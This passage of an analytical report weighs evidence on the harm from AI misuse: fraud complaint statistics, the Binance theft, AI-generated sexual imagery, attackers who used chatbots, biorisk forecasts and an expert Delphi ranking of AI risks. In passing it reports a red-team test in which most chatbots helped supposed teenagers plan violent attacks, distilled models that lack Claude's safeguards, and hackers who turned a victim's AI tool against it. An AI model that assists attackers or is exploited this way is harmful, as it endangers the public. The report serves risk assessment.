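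AI companies often can't see what happens after a user leaves the chat. Anthropic may find propaganda before anyone publishes it, which helps stop a campaign but leaves no harm to measure. It may also never learn whether a stolen identity record led to fraud.

No developer can monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computers. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese military researcher used a privately run model alongside Claude to build software for choosing targets, some of them in Taiwan. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally. The two campaigns in that report used ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI could not tell why.

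This blind spot is growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's open-weight model, matched Claude Mythos 5 on some of AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic's September report contains no hacking case involving a model that strong. If attackers switch to Kimi, the companies could report fewer cases even as attacks become more serious.

Training other models on Claude's answers could make the problem worse. Anthropic says that seven Chinese AI developers have done this with large numbers of answers, and it counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if few of the answers were about those subjects, and it did not pick up Claude's safeguards. This copying can put stronger abilities in models that Anthropic does not control, though it does not directly harm the public.

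The copying also gave Anthropic a rare view of its competitors' users, because Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One group of engineers, who thought they were using DeepSeek, was building a system for a Chinese police department to compare people's movements with police records. Anthropic would not normally have seen this work, so its reports could easily be missing similar projects on other companies' services.

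### The companies' own interests

A dramatic case can make a company's product look powerful and its security team look effective, and it can support policies that help the company. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude, and it uses the biology cases to argue for identity checks and keeping records of conversations. OpenAI depends on data centres, which one of the campaigns in its June report blamed for higher electricity prices.

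The companies' findings can be true despite the conflict of interest. OpenAI acknowledged that people had real concerns about electricity prices, and said it had no evidence that the campaign had changed public opinion. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had failed in several cases. But the companies decide which failures to publish, and outsiders usually can't see the conversations. The findings are most convincing when someone else has found part of the same operation, as Microsoft did with the hotel thefts.

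### Why counting cases does not rank harms

Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations, six weapons cases, five biology cases and one scam. These counts don't measure how serious each kind of misuse is. The scam reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while one influence operation, a set of Kenyan political posts, reached nobody outside its own network, as far as Anthropic could tell.

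The unit of counting varies between reports. OpenAI had reported more than 40 "networks" by October 2025, while Guru and colleagues counted accounts. A single propagandist in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, and Alibaba used thousands. One surveillance case may involve only a handful of accounts but affect a whole country's phone users.

Detection rates can reverse a ranking too. Suppose that 100 hacking groups and 1,000 scam networks use a chatbot. If the company catches half of the hacking groups and 2% of the scam networks, it will report 50 hacking groups and 20 scam networks. Hacking will look two and a half times as common, although there are ten times as many scam networks. Nobody outside the companies knows the real detection rates, and the companies can only estimate them, because they can't count the cases they missed.

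What a company's product can do also limits which kinds of misuse the company can find. Claude did not generate images at the time of the September report, so Anthropic could hardly have caught anyone using Claude to make fake nudes. None of the report's seven areas covers sexual imagery, so a ranking based on its case numbers would count zero cases of that harm.

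## Recorded losses and victims

An AI company that bans a scammer seldom learns who lost money. The best evidence of how much harm people have suffered comes from records kept by police, banks, abuse hotlines and survey researchers. But few of these records reliably show whether the offender used AI, and almost none show whether the crime would have failed without it.

### Fraud complaints that mention AI

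The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime and began tracking AI in 2025. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of that year's 1,008,597 complaints (about 2%) mentioned AI. These complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses (about 4%).

The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, twice the overall average. The difference comes mostly from investment fraud, not from AI doubling what a scammer can take. Investment fraud, which can take all of a victim's savings, makes up 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. Without it, the averages are close, at about $14,500 for complaints that mentioned AI and $13,100 for all complaints.

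| Crime type | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
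| Fake jobs | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

The shares probably depend partly on whether victims can tell that AI was used. Someone who invested after watching a fake video of a celebrity may later realise that AI made it, but an accountant who paid a false invoice has no way to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email. So the 1% figure for business email fraud is weak evidence against the forecast in Murray and colleagues' risk models, where simulated experts expected AI to increase losses most for phishing and business email fraud.

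The FBI points to the gap between total investment losses ($8.6 billion) and those reported as involving AI ($632 million) as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. This is likely, but the gap doesn't prove it, because it would also appear if most investment scammers still worked without AI.

The figure could also be too high, because the FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI. In 2024 the American commodities regulator warned of swindlers who promised huge returns from AI trading software. A victim of such a scheme would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if the software never existed and the swindler used no AI. Investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses, so such complaints could inflate the figure considerably.

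### A larger estimate

Many fraud victims don't report the crime. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to correct for this by multiplying the FBI's loss figures by 7.1, because only about 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 government survey had reported the crime to law enforcement (1 divided by 0.14 is roughly 7.1). This raises total losses to $148.2 billion and AI-related losses to $6.3 billion. The federation calls this conservative because some studies have found reporting rates of only 4% to 5%, which would imply AI-related losses of about $18 billion to $22 billion.

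The correction is probably too large. The 14% is a share of victims, but the federation applies it to dollars, and people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it. Suppose ten people lose $100,000 each and half report it, while 90 people lose $1,000 each and a tenth report it. Then 14% of the victims have reported, but their reports cover $509,000 of the $1.09 million lost, so the right multiplier is about 2.1, not 7.1.

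Other errors make the estimate too low. A victim who told only the local police counts as having reported in the survey but may be missing from the FBI's data. Multiplying also doesn't account for victims who reported a fraud without noticing the AI. The true figure for the United States could plausibly be several times the FBI's $893 million, but $6.3 billion is only an extrapolation.

### How much of the fraud AI added

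Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not measure marginal harm, meaning the loss that AI added. For example, a victim might report losing $12,000 to a scammer who used a chatbot. AI added only $2,000 of that loss if the scammer could have stolen $10,000 with an old script, but all of it if the scammer would otherwise have given up.

AI's contribution is hard to see in the overall trend. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They then grew by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years, more slowly than before. AI may still have made a difference, since the pandemic had pushed much of life online and growth might have slowed further without AI. But losses had already been rising quickly before chatbots, so the recent rise alone isn't enough to show that AI caused all of it.

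British figures support the same conclusion. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts fraud from its members' records, so its figures depend less on victims filing complaints with the police. It reported that criminals stole £1.17 billion in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. Losses from payments that scammers tricked victims into making fell by 2% to about £451 million, and the number of such cases fell by about a fifth. British scammers had the same chatbots as American ones. Better defences by banks may have offset AI's help, or the help may have been small. We can't tell which from UK Finance's totals, because they do not separate fraud that used AI.

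Individual cases show AI's role more clearly, but not whether the fraud depended on it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call on which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. The criminals could hardly have staged that call without AI. But between 2013 and 2015 a Lithuanian man took more than $100 million from Google and Facebook with forged invoices and emails. AI gave the Hong Kong criminals a new way to overcome an employee's suspicion, but we cannot know whether an older method would also have worked.

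### The Binance theft

The same problem arises with what may be the largest theft ever. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in digital currency from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered programming tool he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, on behalf of a company that did not exist. After several interviews he downloaded a "coding test" containing malware.

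On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five online wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

On one reading, AI contributed very little. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. Everything else used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and stolen credentials. "None of it required a model," Segal said. The group's record supports this view, since the FBI also holds it responsible for taking $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, another theft that began with a developer's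 compromised computer.

On the other reading, the hackers probably used AI in ways that Binance could not see. According to Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, experts interviewed by Bloomberg believe that North Korean groups may use AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. They point to how complex and precise recent attacks have become. One noted that North Korea stole roughly as much that evening as in the previous six years combined.

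This second reading is unconfirmed, and the evidence for it is indirect. Five months of patient work by skilled people would also look precise, and the sum depended as much on the amount in the wallets as on the hackers' skill. But the first reading also goes further than the evidence supports. Binance can examine only its own computers, so it would not know if a chatbot had written the fake recruiter's messages.

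Even for the one confirmed use of AI, it is hard to determine how much of the theft to attribute to AI. The case counts as misuse because the hackers deliberately used an AI system to cause harm. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that the hackers used the tool to reach a digital key for deploying software inside the company. One could attribute the whole theft to AI if they had no other way to reach that key, but if they would have found another way within a week, AI only saved them a week.

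Counting the theft as AI-enabled would add about seven times the $893 million in AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025.

The gross figure also overstates the lasting loss. By 3 November, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. Binance said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026), so few customers may end up poorer. The more serious harm may come from how North Korea spends the remaining stolen money, because the US government says such thefts help pay for North Korean weapons programmes.

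Recorded losses from ordinary cybercrime, by contrast, are far too low. The FBI lists $32 million for ransomware, but this normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and repair costs. Some victims also report no loss at all, so a hospital that cancelled operations for a week might add nothing to the total.

### Sexual images of children

If investigators can establish that a sexual image is synthetic, they know AI played a part. The difficulty is finding the images and the people in them.

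The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, confirmed 311,610 reports of such material in 2025. AI-generated material is a small but growing part of what it finds, with 8,029 images and videos that year, up 14% from 2024 (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*). Of the AI videos, 65% fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of other videos.

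The Internet Watch Foundation's most quoted statistic is a 26,362% rise in AI videos, from 13 to 3,440, reported in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). The growth is real and alarming, but the percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was so small. AI videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in the charity's *Executive Summary IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

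If the total rose by only 14% while videos rose by more than 3,400, the number of AI still images must have fallen from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF then found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end with nearly three times as many as 2025, but less than twice as many as 2024. These changes may partly reflect where analysts looked, since one collection can hold thousands of images.

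Girls appeared in 98% of the 2026 AI images for which the IWF recorded age and gender. The share in non-AI imagery was 77% in 2025, according to CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025*. Many of the AI videos show real, recognisable children. Some may never have met the offender, and others may be past abuse victims whose images offenders have used to make new ones.

Counts of "AI-related" reports can be misleading. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from technology companies, got about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found existing child sexual abuse images while checking material collected to train AI models. Because those reports didn't concern people using AI to make new images, the totals don't show a fifteenfold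 rise in misuse.

Surveys find far more victims than hotlines do. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, this was one child in 25. The estimate is extrapolated from interviews, and a child may not know whether an image exists or how it was made. Still, the estimate is about 150 times the number of AI images and videos the IWF found in 2025.

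The two numbers can both be right, because they measure different things. The IWF counts criminal files that its analysts have seen, while UNICEF estimates how many children have been targeted, mostly in places the analysts can't search. A picture shared around a school by private message may reach everyone the victim knows without reaching a hotline. Realistic fakes can also be miscounted as real photographs. *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell the two apart.

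### Sexual images of adults

No hotline publishes a comparable count for adults, although women are the main targets. The best evidence of scale comes from a scandal at the start of 2026, when users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The first estimate is statistically reliable, but the second is based on about 100 images in the sample, so it could easily be off by a fifth.

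The group counted revealing clothing as "sexualised" and did not examine the requests behind the images. Its count therefore included some images of imaginary people and of users who had uploaded pictures of themselves. The number of non-consensual images must be lower than 3 million, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations in January, and xAI restricted the feature.

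Grok's images were unusually easy to count because it posted them publicly, whereas dedicated "nudify" apps deliver theirs privately. The case also shows how quickly a single product decision can change the amount of harm. When a popular service offers to make such images, people who would never have installed a nudify app can request them with one sentence.

Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm done by sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. People under 20 filed 11,316 of them and lost an average of about $115. That year a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after someone demanded $3,000 over an AI-generated nude image of him, according to his family. The FBI does not say how many sextortion cases involved AI, but 1,764 complaints in the wider category of extortion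 mentioned it.

AI's causal role is clearer in sexual deepfakes than in any other kind of misuse. People could already fake nudes with photo-editing software, but it took skill and time, and few teenagers did it to their classmates. The main uncertainty is whether images of children who don't exist replace material made by abusing a child or increase the demand for it.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

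Police often recover a violent offender's phone or computer, which can provide very good evidence that the offender used a chatbot. Several such cases are public.

On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, killing himself and slightly injuring seven others. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He died and four others were hurt. American investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosions, and they charged a second man with supplying him with chemicals.

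Two shootings were deadlier. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and Florida's attorney general later began investigating OpenAI over the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over violent content but had not told the police, because it did not consider the threat imminent.

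These four cases differ in what AI may have contributed, so it would be a mistake to count them all as attacks that AI made possible. In the two bombings, the attackers looked for technical information. In Tumbler Ridge, the public evidence shows a troubled person describing violence to a chatbot, and the main failure may have been a missed warning.

Some attackers would be expected to use chatbots even if chatbots didn't help them. If 40% of young adults regularly used chatbots (an invented figure), about 40% of young attackers would too. To find AI's effect, researchers would need to compare how effectively attackers planned with chatbots and with search engines, or determine whether attacks had become more frequent. There are too few cases to do either.

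For a study published in March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenage boys and asked ten popular chatbots about planning shootings, bombings and assassinations. Eight of the ten usually gave some assistance, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI usually refused. The testers did not compare the answers with what a search engine would have offered, so the study measures how often chatbots help, but not how much more they help than a search engine would. A chatbot might still be more dangerous than a search engine if it encourages someone who is wavering, which a test with actors can't measure.

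### No biological attack on record

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help. The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed involved working scientists, and none involved a known attack.

The absence of such attacks is good evidence against the most extreme view, that chatbots have already made them easy for any angry person. If that were true, four years of widespread use would probably have produced an attack, or at least several well-documented attempts. The absence is almost useless for judging some other claims.

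But four years is too short a period to measure a small probability. Even if the chance of an attack were 50% each year, four years would pass without one about 6% of the time. With the yearly chances in Righetti's model, four years without an attack would be at least 96% likely, with or without more capable AI.

The relevant period may also be shorter than four years. The chatbots of 2023 could provide much less virology knowledge than today's, so the record from those years is weak evidence about the risk from current models. Because an attacker would need months or years to prepare, a model released this summer could have helped someone whose work will not become visible until much later.

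A lack of recorded cases is strong evidence against a common harm such as fraud, but very weak evidence against a rare one such as a biological attack. If AI added thousands of scams a year, a year with no complaints would be nearly impossible. For biological weapons, records of failed attempts would be more useful evidence, because failures should be more frequent than successes. However, governments may keep failed attempts secret, and a failure in somebody's garage may leave no trace.

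### Incident databases and uncounted harms

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents gathered from news stories. We cannot compare these harms by counting its entries, because not every entry records damage. *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), for example, describes AI preventing harm. That entry appeared in May, five months before hackers robbed Binance, and an AI system wrote its summary.

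Databases built from news reports also favor incidents that reporters find interesting. A bombing in which the attacker used ChatGPT will get an entry, but most of the 22,364 Americans whose fraud complaints mentioned AI will not. The number of entries may rise because AI is causing more harm, because more reporters are covering AI, or because more crimes involve AI incidentally.

Political manipulation and surveillance leave even less evidence of harm. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. The regulator fined the man responsible $6 million, but nobody established how many people stayed at home. A voter who believes propaganda has no reason to complain about it. Someone the secret police used AI to find may not know that AI was involved, or may be in prison.

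The table rates confidence that AI caused the recorded harm, meaning that much of it would not have happened otherwise.

| Kind of misuse | Recorded harm | Confidence that AI caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $893 million in US complaints mentioning AI in 2025; perhaps several times more unreported | Low to medium; AI was probably present in many cases, but similar frauds were common before it |
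| Cyber operations | About $6.3 billion taken from Binance, of which $2.85 billion was soon frozen or intercepted | Low; the hackers used the victim's AI tool, but may not have needed it |
| Sexual imagery of children | 8,029 AI images and videos found by the IWF in 2025; a survey estimate of 1.2 million children in 11 countries | High for fakes of real children; lower for the exact numbers |
| Sexual imagery of adults | An estimated 3 million sexualised Grok images in 11 days, including some that appeared to show children; an unknown share were non-consensual | High |
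| Violence | Four public cases in which attackers or suspects had used chatbots, with ten victims killed | Low |
| Biological weapons | No mass-casualty attack on public record | Nothing to attribute |
| Manipulation | Known campaigns, but no count of changed votes or decisions | Low |
| Surveillance and repression | Known systems, but no count of people harmed | Low, mainly because victims and outsiders can't see how governments use them |

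## Expert rankings and forecasts

Experts can give an opinion on both a biological attack that hasn't happened and propaganda whose effects nobody can count, while police reports and hotline counts are of little use for comparing the two. The broadest recent attempt to collect such opinions is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 specialists from 37 countries judged 24 AI risks. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the study with the University of Queensland.

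### How the experts scored the risks

The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge of it.

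For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
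| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech asked participants to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. The researchers then averaged the levels, weighting each by its probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm scores 2.55.

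Participants did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments continued their existing practices ("business as usual") and once assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Three of the 24 categories cover deliberate misuse.

| Category | Participants claiming expertise | Severity score, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
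|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 96 | 3.44 or lower | At least 5% | 5% to 10% | 22.1% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 93 | 3.44 or lower | At least 5% | 5% to 10% | 21.6% or lower |

The limits in the last two rows follow from the overall results. Neither category had one of the five highest severity scores, the lowest of which was 3.44. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five stayed above 10%. Weapons and cyberattacks was the only misuse category among those five.

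The panel therefore ranked weapons and hacking above fraud and propaganda, both on severity and as a general concern. This somewhat supports prioritizing the misuse with the worst possible outcomes, but the scores can't support a finer ranking.

### Scores that barely differ

The category of weapons and cyberattacks tied for first place with two other risks at 3.49. One was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system's own behaviour. The other was "competitive dynamics", meaning companies and countries racing to release AI before it is safe. The concentration of power came fourth at 3.47, and false information came fifth at 3.44. The gap of 0.05 between first and fifth place, on a scale from 1 to 5, is far too small to base a policy on.

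The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, from 21.5% for weapons and cyberattacks (95% interval 15.1–27.5%) to 12.8% for false information (8.9–18.1%), but the intervals overlap. The intervals come from resampling the participants' answers, so they show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that such experts are all wrong in the same direction.

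Average severity also hides the tail risk that matters most in biology. Suppose one harm is certain to kill 50 people, while another has a 50% chance of killing nobody and a 50% chance of killing two million. Both have an average severity of 3, although the second has an expected death toll of one million. The top level includes both one million deaths and human extinction, and a score of 4 could mean 200 deaths or 900,000.

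### Categories that mix different risks

Biological weapons and hacking share a category, so readers can't tell from the score which worried the experts more. The comments suggest that hacking had a large influence on the score. The researchers published five comments on this category, chosen partly because they reflected views that several experts held. Four are about cyberattacks, and the fifth mentions biological and chemical tools only in passing.

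This category also overlaps with "dangerous capabilities". The study acknowledges that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, so the two high scores may partly reflect the same fear.

The fraud category groups humiliating or sexual images with blackmail, financial scams and cheating on schoolwork, so a low score for the category would not mean that the experts considered sexual deepfakes unimportant.

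MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "false information" as only the errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, which excludes deliberate misuse. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), blurred this distinction by describing the risk as the creation and spread of "sophisticated false information". Some participants blurred it too, with one commenting on scams and another on governments that use lies to stay in power. The score of 3.44 is therefore an unreliable measure of accidental error, and it is not a score for propaganda.

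### A million deaths or $100 billion

The severity scale treats a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equally catastrophic, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. Fraud or hacking therefore counts as a catastrophe on this scale much more easily than a disease does.

Fraud might reach the threshold without getting any worse. Americans reported almost $21 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to about $104 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of the 2025 losses, or about $4.5 billion over five years, which would only count as "severe". The level depends on how much of the fraud an expert attributes to AI, and on whether the expert adds up five years of losses or imagines a single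 event.

The participants didn't all count the same kind of harm. One counted everyday losses and wrote that AI scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently having spread the $100 billion threshold over five years. Another gave fraud a 5% chance of causing severe harm, based on a rare disaster in which a criminal manipulates someone with access to a power grid or hospital.

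The study reports average probabilities, so a few experts who read the question unusually could have had a large effect on the results. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and a tenth expert puts it at 100% because losses are already high enough to count as one, the average is 10.9%. That passes the study's 10% mark but is not close to any expert's estimate. The median, or middle answer, would be 1%.

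Participants were also not asked to subtract the harm that would happen without AI. One participant, commenting on a different risk, asked whether the scale measured absolute harm or harm relative to a world without AI. This distinction could completely change the estimates for fraud and hacking, which were already common. It matters less for sexual deepfakes, because most would not exist without AI.

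The researchers knew about several of these problems. After a pilot test with six experts, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. As a result, no level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. They also warn that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, but say that a single scale for 24 risks had to be imprecise.

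### Different numbers in the news

Experts in this study put the chance of weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe at 21% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. The study did not specify the mitigations, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests while another imagined strict laws. The difference of nine percentage points therefore can't be credited to any particular policy.

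Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* overstated the study's result by opening with a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, because a large enough financial loss would also count, even with no deaths. Weapons and cyberattacks were the experts' most common top concern in the study, but PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reported that it was fraud and scams, at 27%.

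MIT Sloan notes that the risk categories overlap and may affect one another, so their probabilities also should not be combined as if they were independent. One attack on a power grid could count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability and a governance failure. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Treating those 18 risks as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 85% or higher.

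The estimates are also a year old. One participant predicted that by 2030 AI agents would be able to overcome any digital security challenge solvable in 2025. About a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. A panel meeting today might score hacking higher, or it might give more weight to how quickly defenders are adopting the same tools.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

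The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked a much narrower question in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to estimate the yearly chance that human action would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people.

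| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| The same, but the models stay closed with strong safeguards, and DNA-order screening is mandatory | 0.4% |

If the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, that would mean at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. A 1.5% yearly chance comes to about 7% over five years. That is well below the Delphi study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, but the 7% covers only epidemics, and the Delphi study uses a higher threshold of a million deaths.

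The fivefold increase resembles the result of Righetti's model, in which a more capable AI system raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence that the estimates are right. The institute's question includes epidemics caused by governments, while Righetti modelled only lone attackers and very small groups. People who study biosecurity also rely on the same few historical cases, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

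The third estimate, 0.4%, is the most useful for policy because it implies that two specific measures could remove most of the added risk. But it applies only if both measures are in place, and open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones, at least in hacking. It would therefore be wrong to quote 0.4% as the risk today.

### Two early checks on the experts

Nobody can check a 1.5% yearly forecast by waiting a few years. But experts also predict things that happen sooner, such as test scores and laboratory results, and some of those predictions have already proved wrong.

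The institute collected its forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025. Most participants did not expect an LLM to match the top team of virologists before 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in the spring of 2025, which met the condition for the 1.5% estimate about five years early.

The Active Site trial's designers erred in the opposite direction. With or without AI, far fewer novices completed the core laboratory workflow than the designers had planned for.

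| Group | Planned completions | Actual completions | Planned number divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| AI and internet | 31 | 4 | 7.8 |
| Both groups | 45 | 9 | 5.0 |

These planning figures helped the team decide how many people to recruit and were not a formal forecast. But the designers were far too optimistic even about the group without AI, so misjudging the chatbots can't be the whole explanation.

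Both errors affect how to interpret the 1.5% estimate. The experts gave it by imagining what people could do with an LLM that matched top virologists on a written test. Such models existed by mid-2025, yet novices using the latest models did not clearly do better in the laboratory. An expert who assumed that a high test score would soon lead to laboratory success should probably lower the estimate for novices. An expert mainly worried about trained biologists would have less reason to lower it, because the trial did not include them.

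The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. Underestimating AI progress means a danger may arrive sooner than expected, while overestimating novices means a given test score may be less dangerous than expected. The second error may also shrink as models improve, because the newest models avoid some of the mistakes that misled people in the trial.

### Whether any panel can give reliable odds

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they find out the next day whether it rained. Nobody has had this kind of feedback on forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics. Discussion can correct experts' misunderstandings and bring up reasons some of them had missed, but it can't supply data that none of them has.

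The Delphi researchers acknowledge that their participants are specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. In long-range forecasting research, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters have. Specialists may know about dangers that generalists miss, but people who already worry about a risk are also more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey.

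The study reports that its results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", meaning a factor of ten. That is a very loose standard for setting priorities. If the true chance for weapons and cyberattacks were a tenth of the panel's estimate, it would be about 2%, lower than the panel's estimate for any of the 24 risks, even with mitigations.

Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but most of these figures can't be compared directly with the Delphi results. One tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study counted events that caused a million deaths or a large financial loss. Such differences in definition could explain much of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

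Expert panels are more reliable at ranking very different risks than at estimating exact odds. An expert can have good reason to think that a contagious pathogen could kill more people than a phishing campaign without knowing whether the chance of a biological attack is 0.1% or 1% a year. But a ranking by total expected harm depends on those odds, and a tenfold error in them can reverse it.

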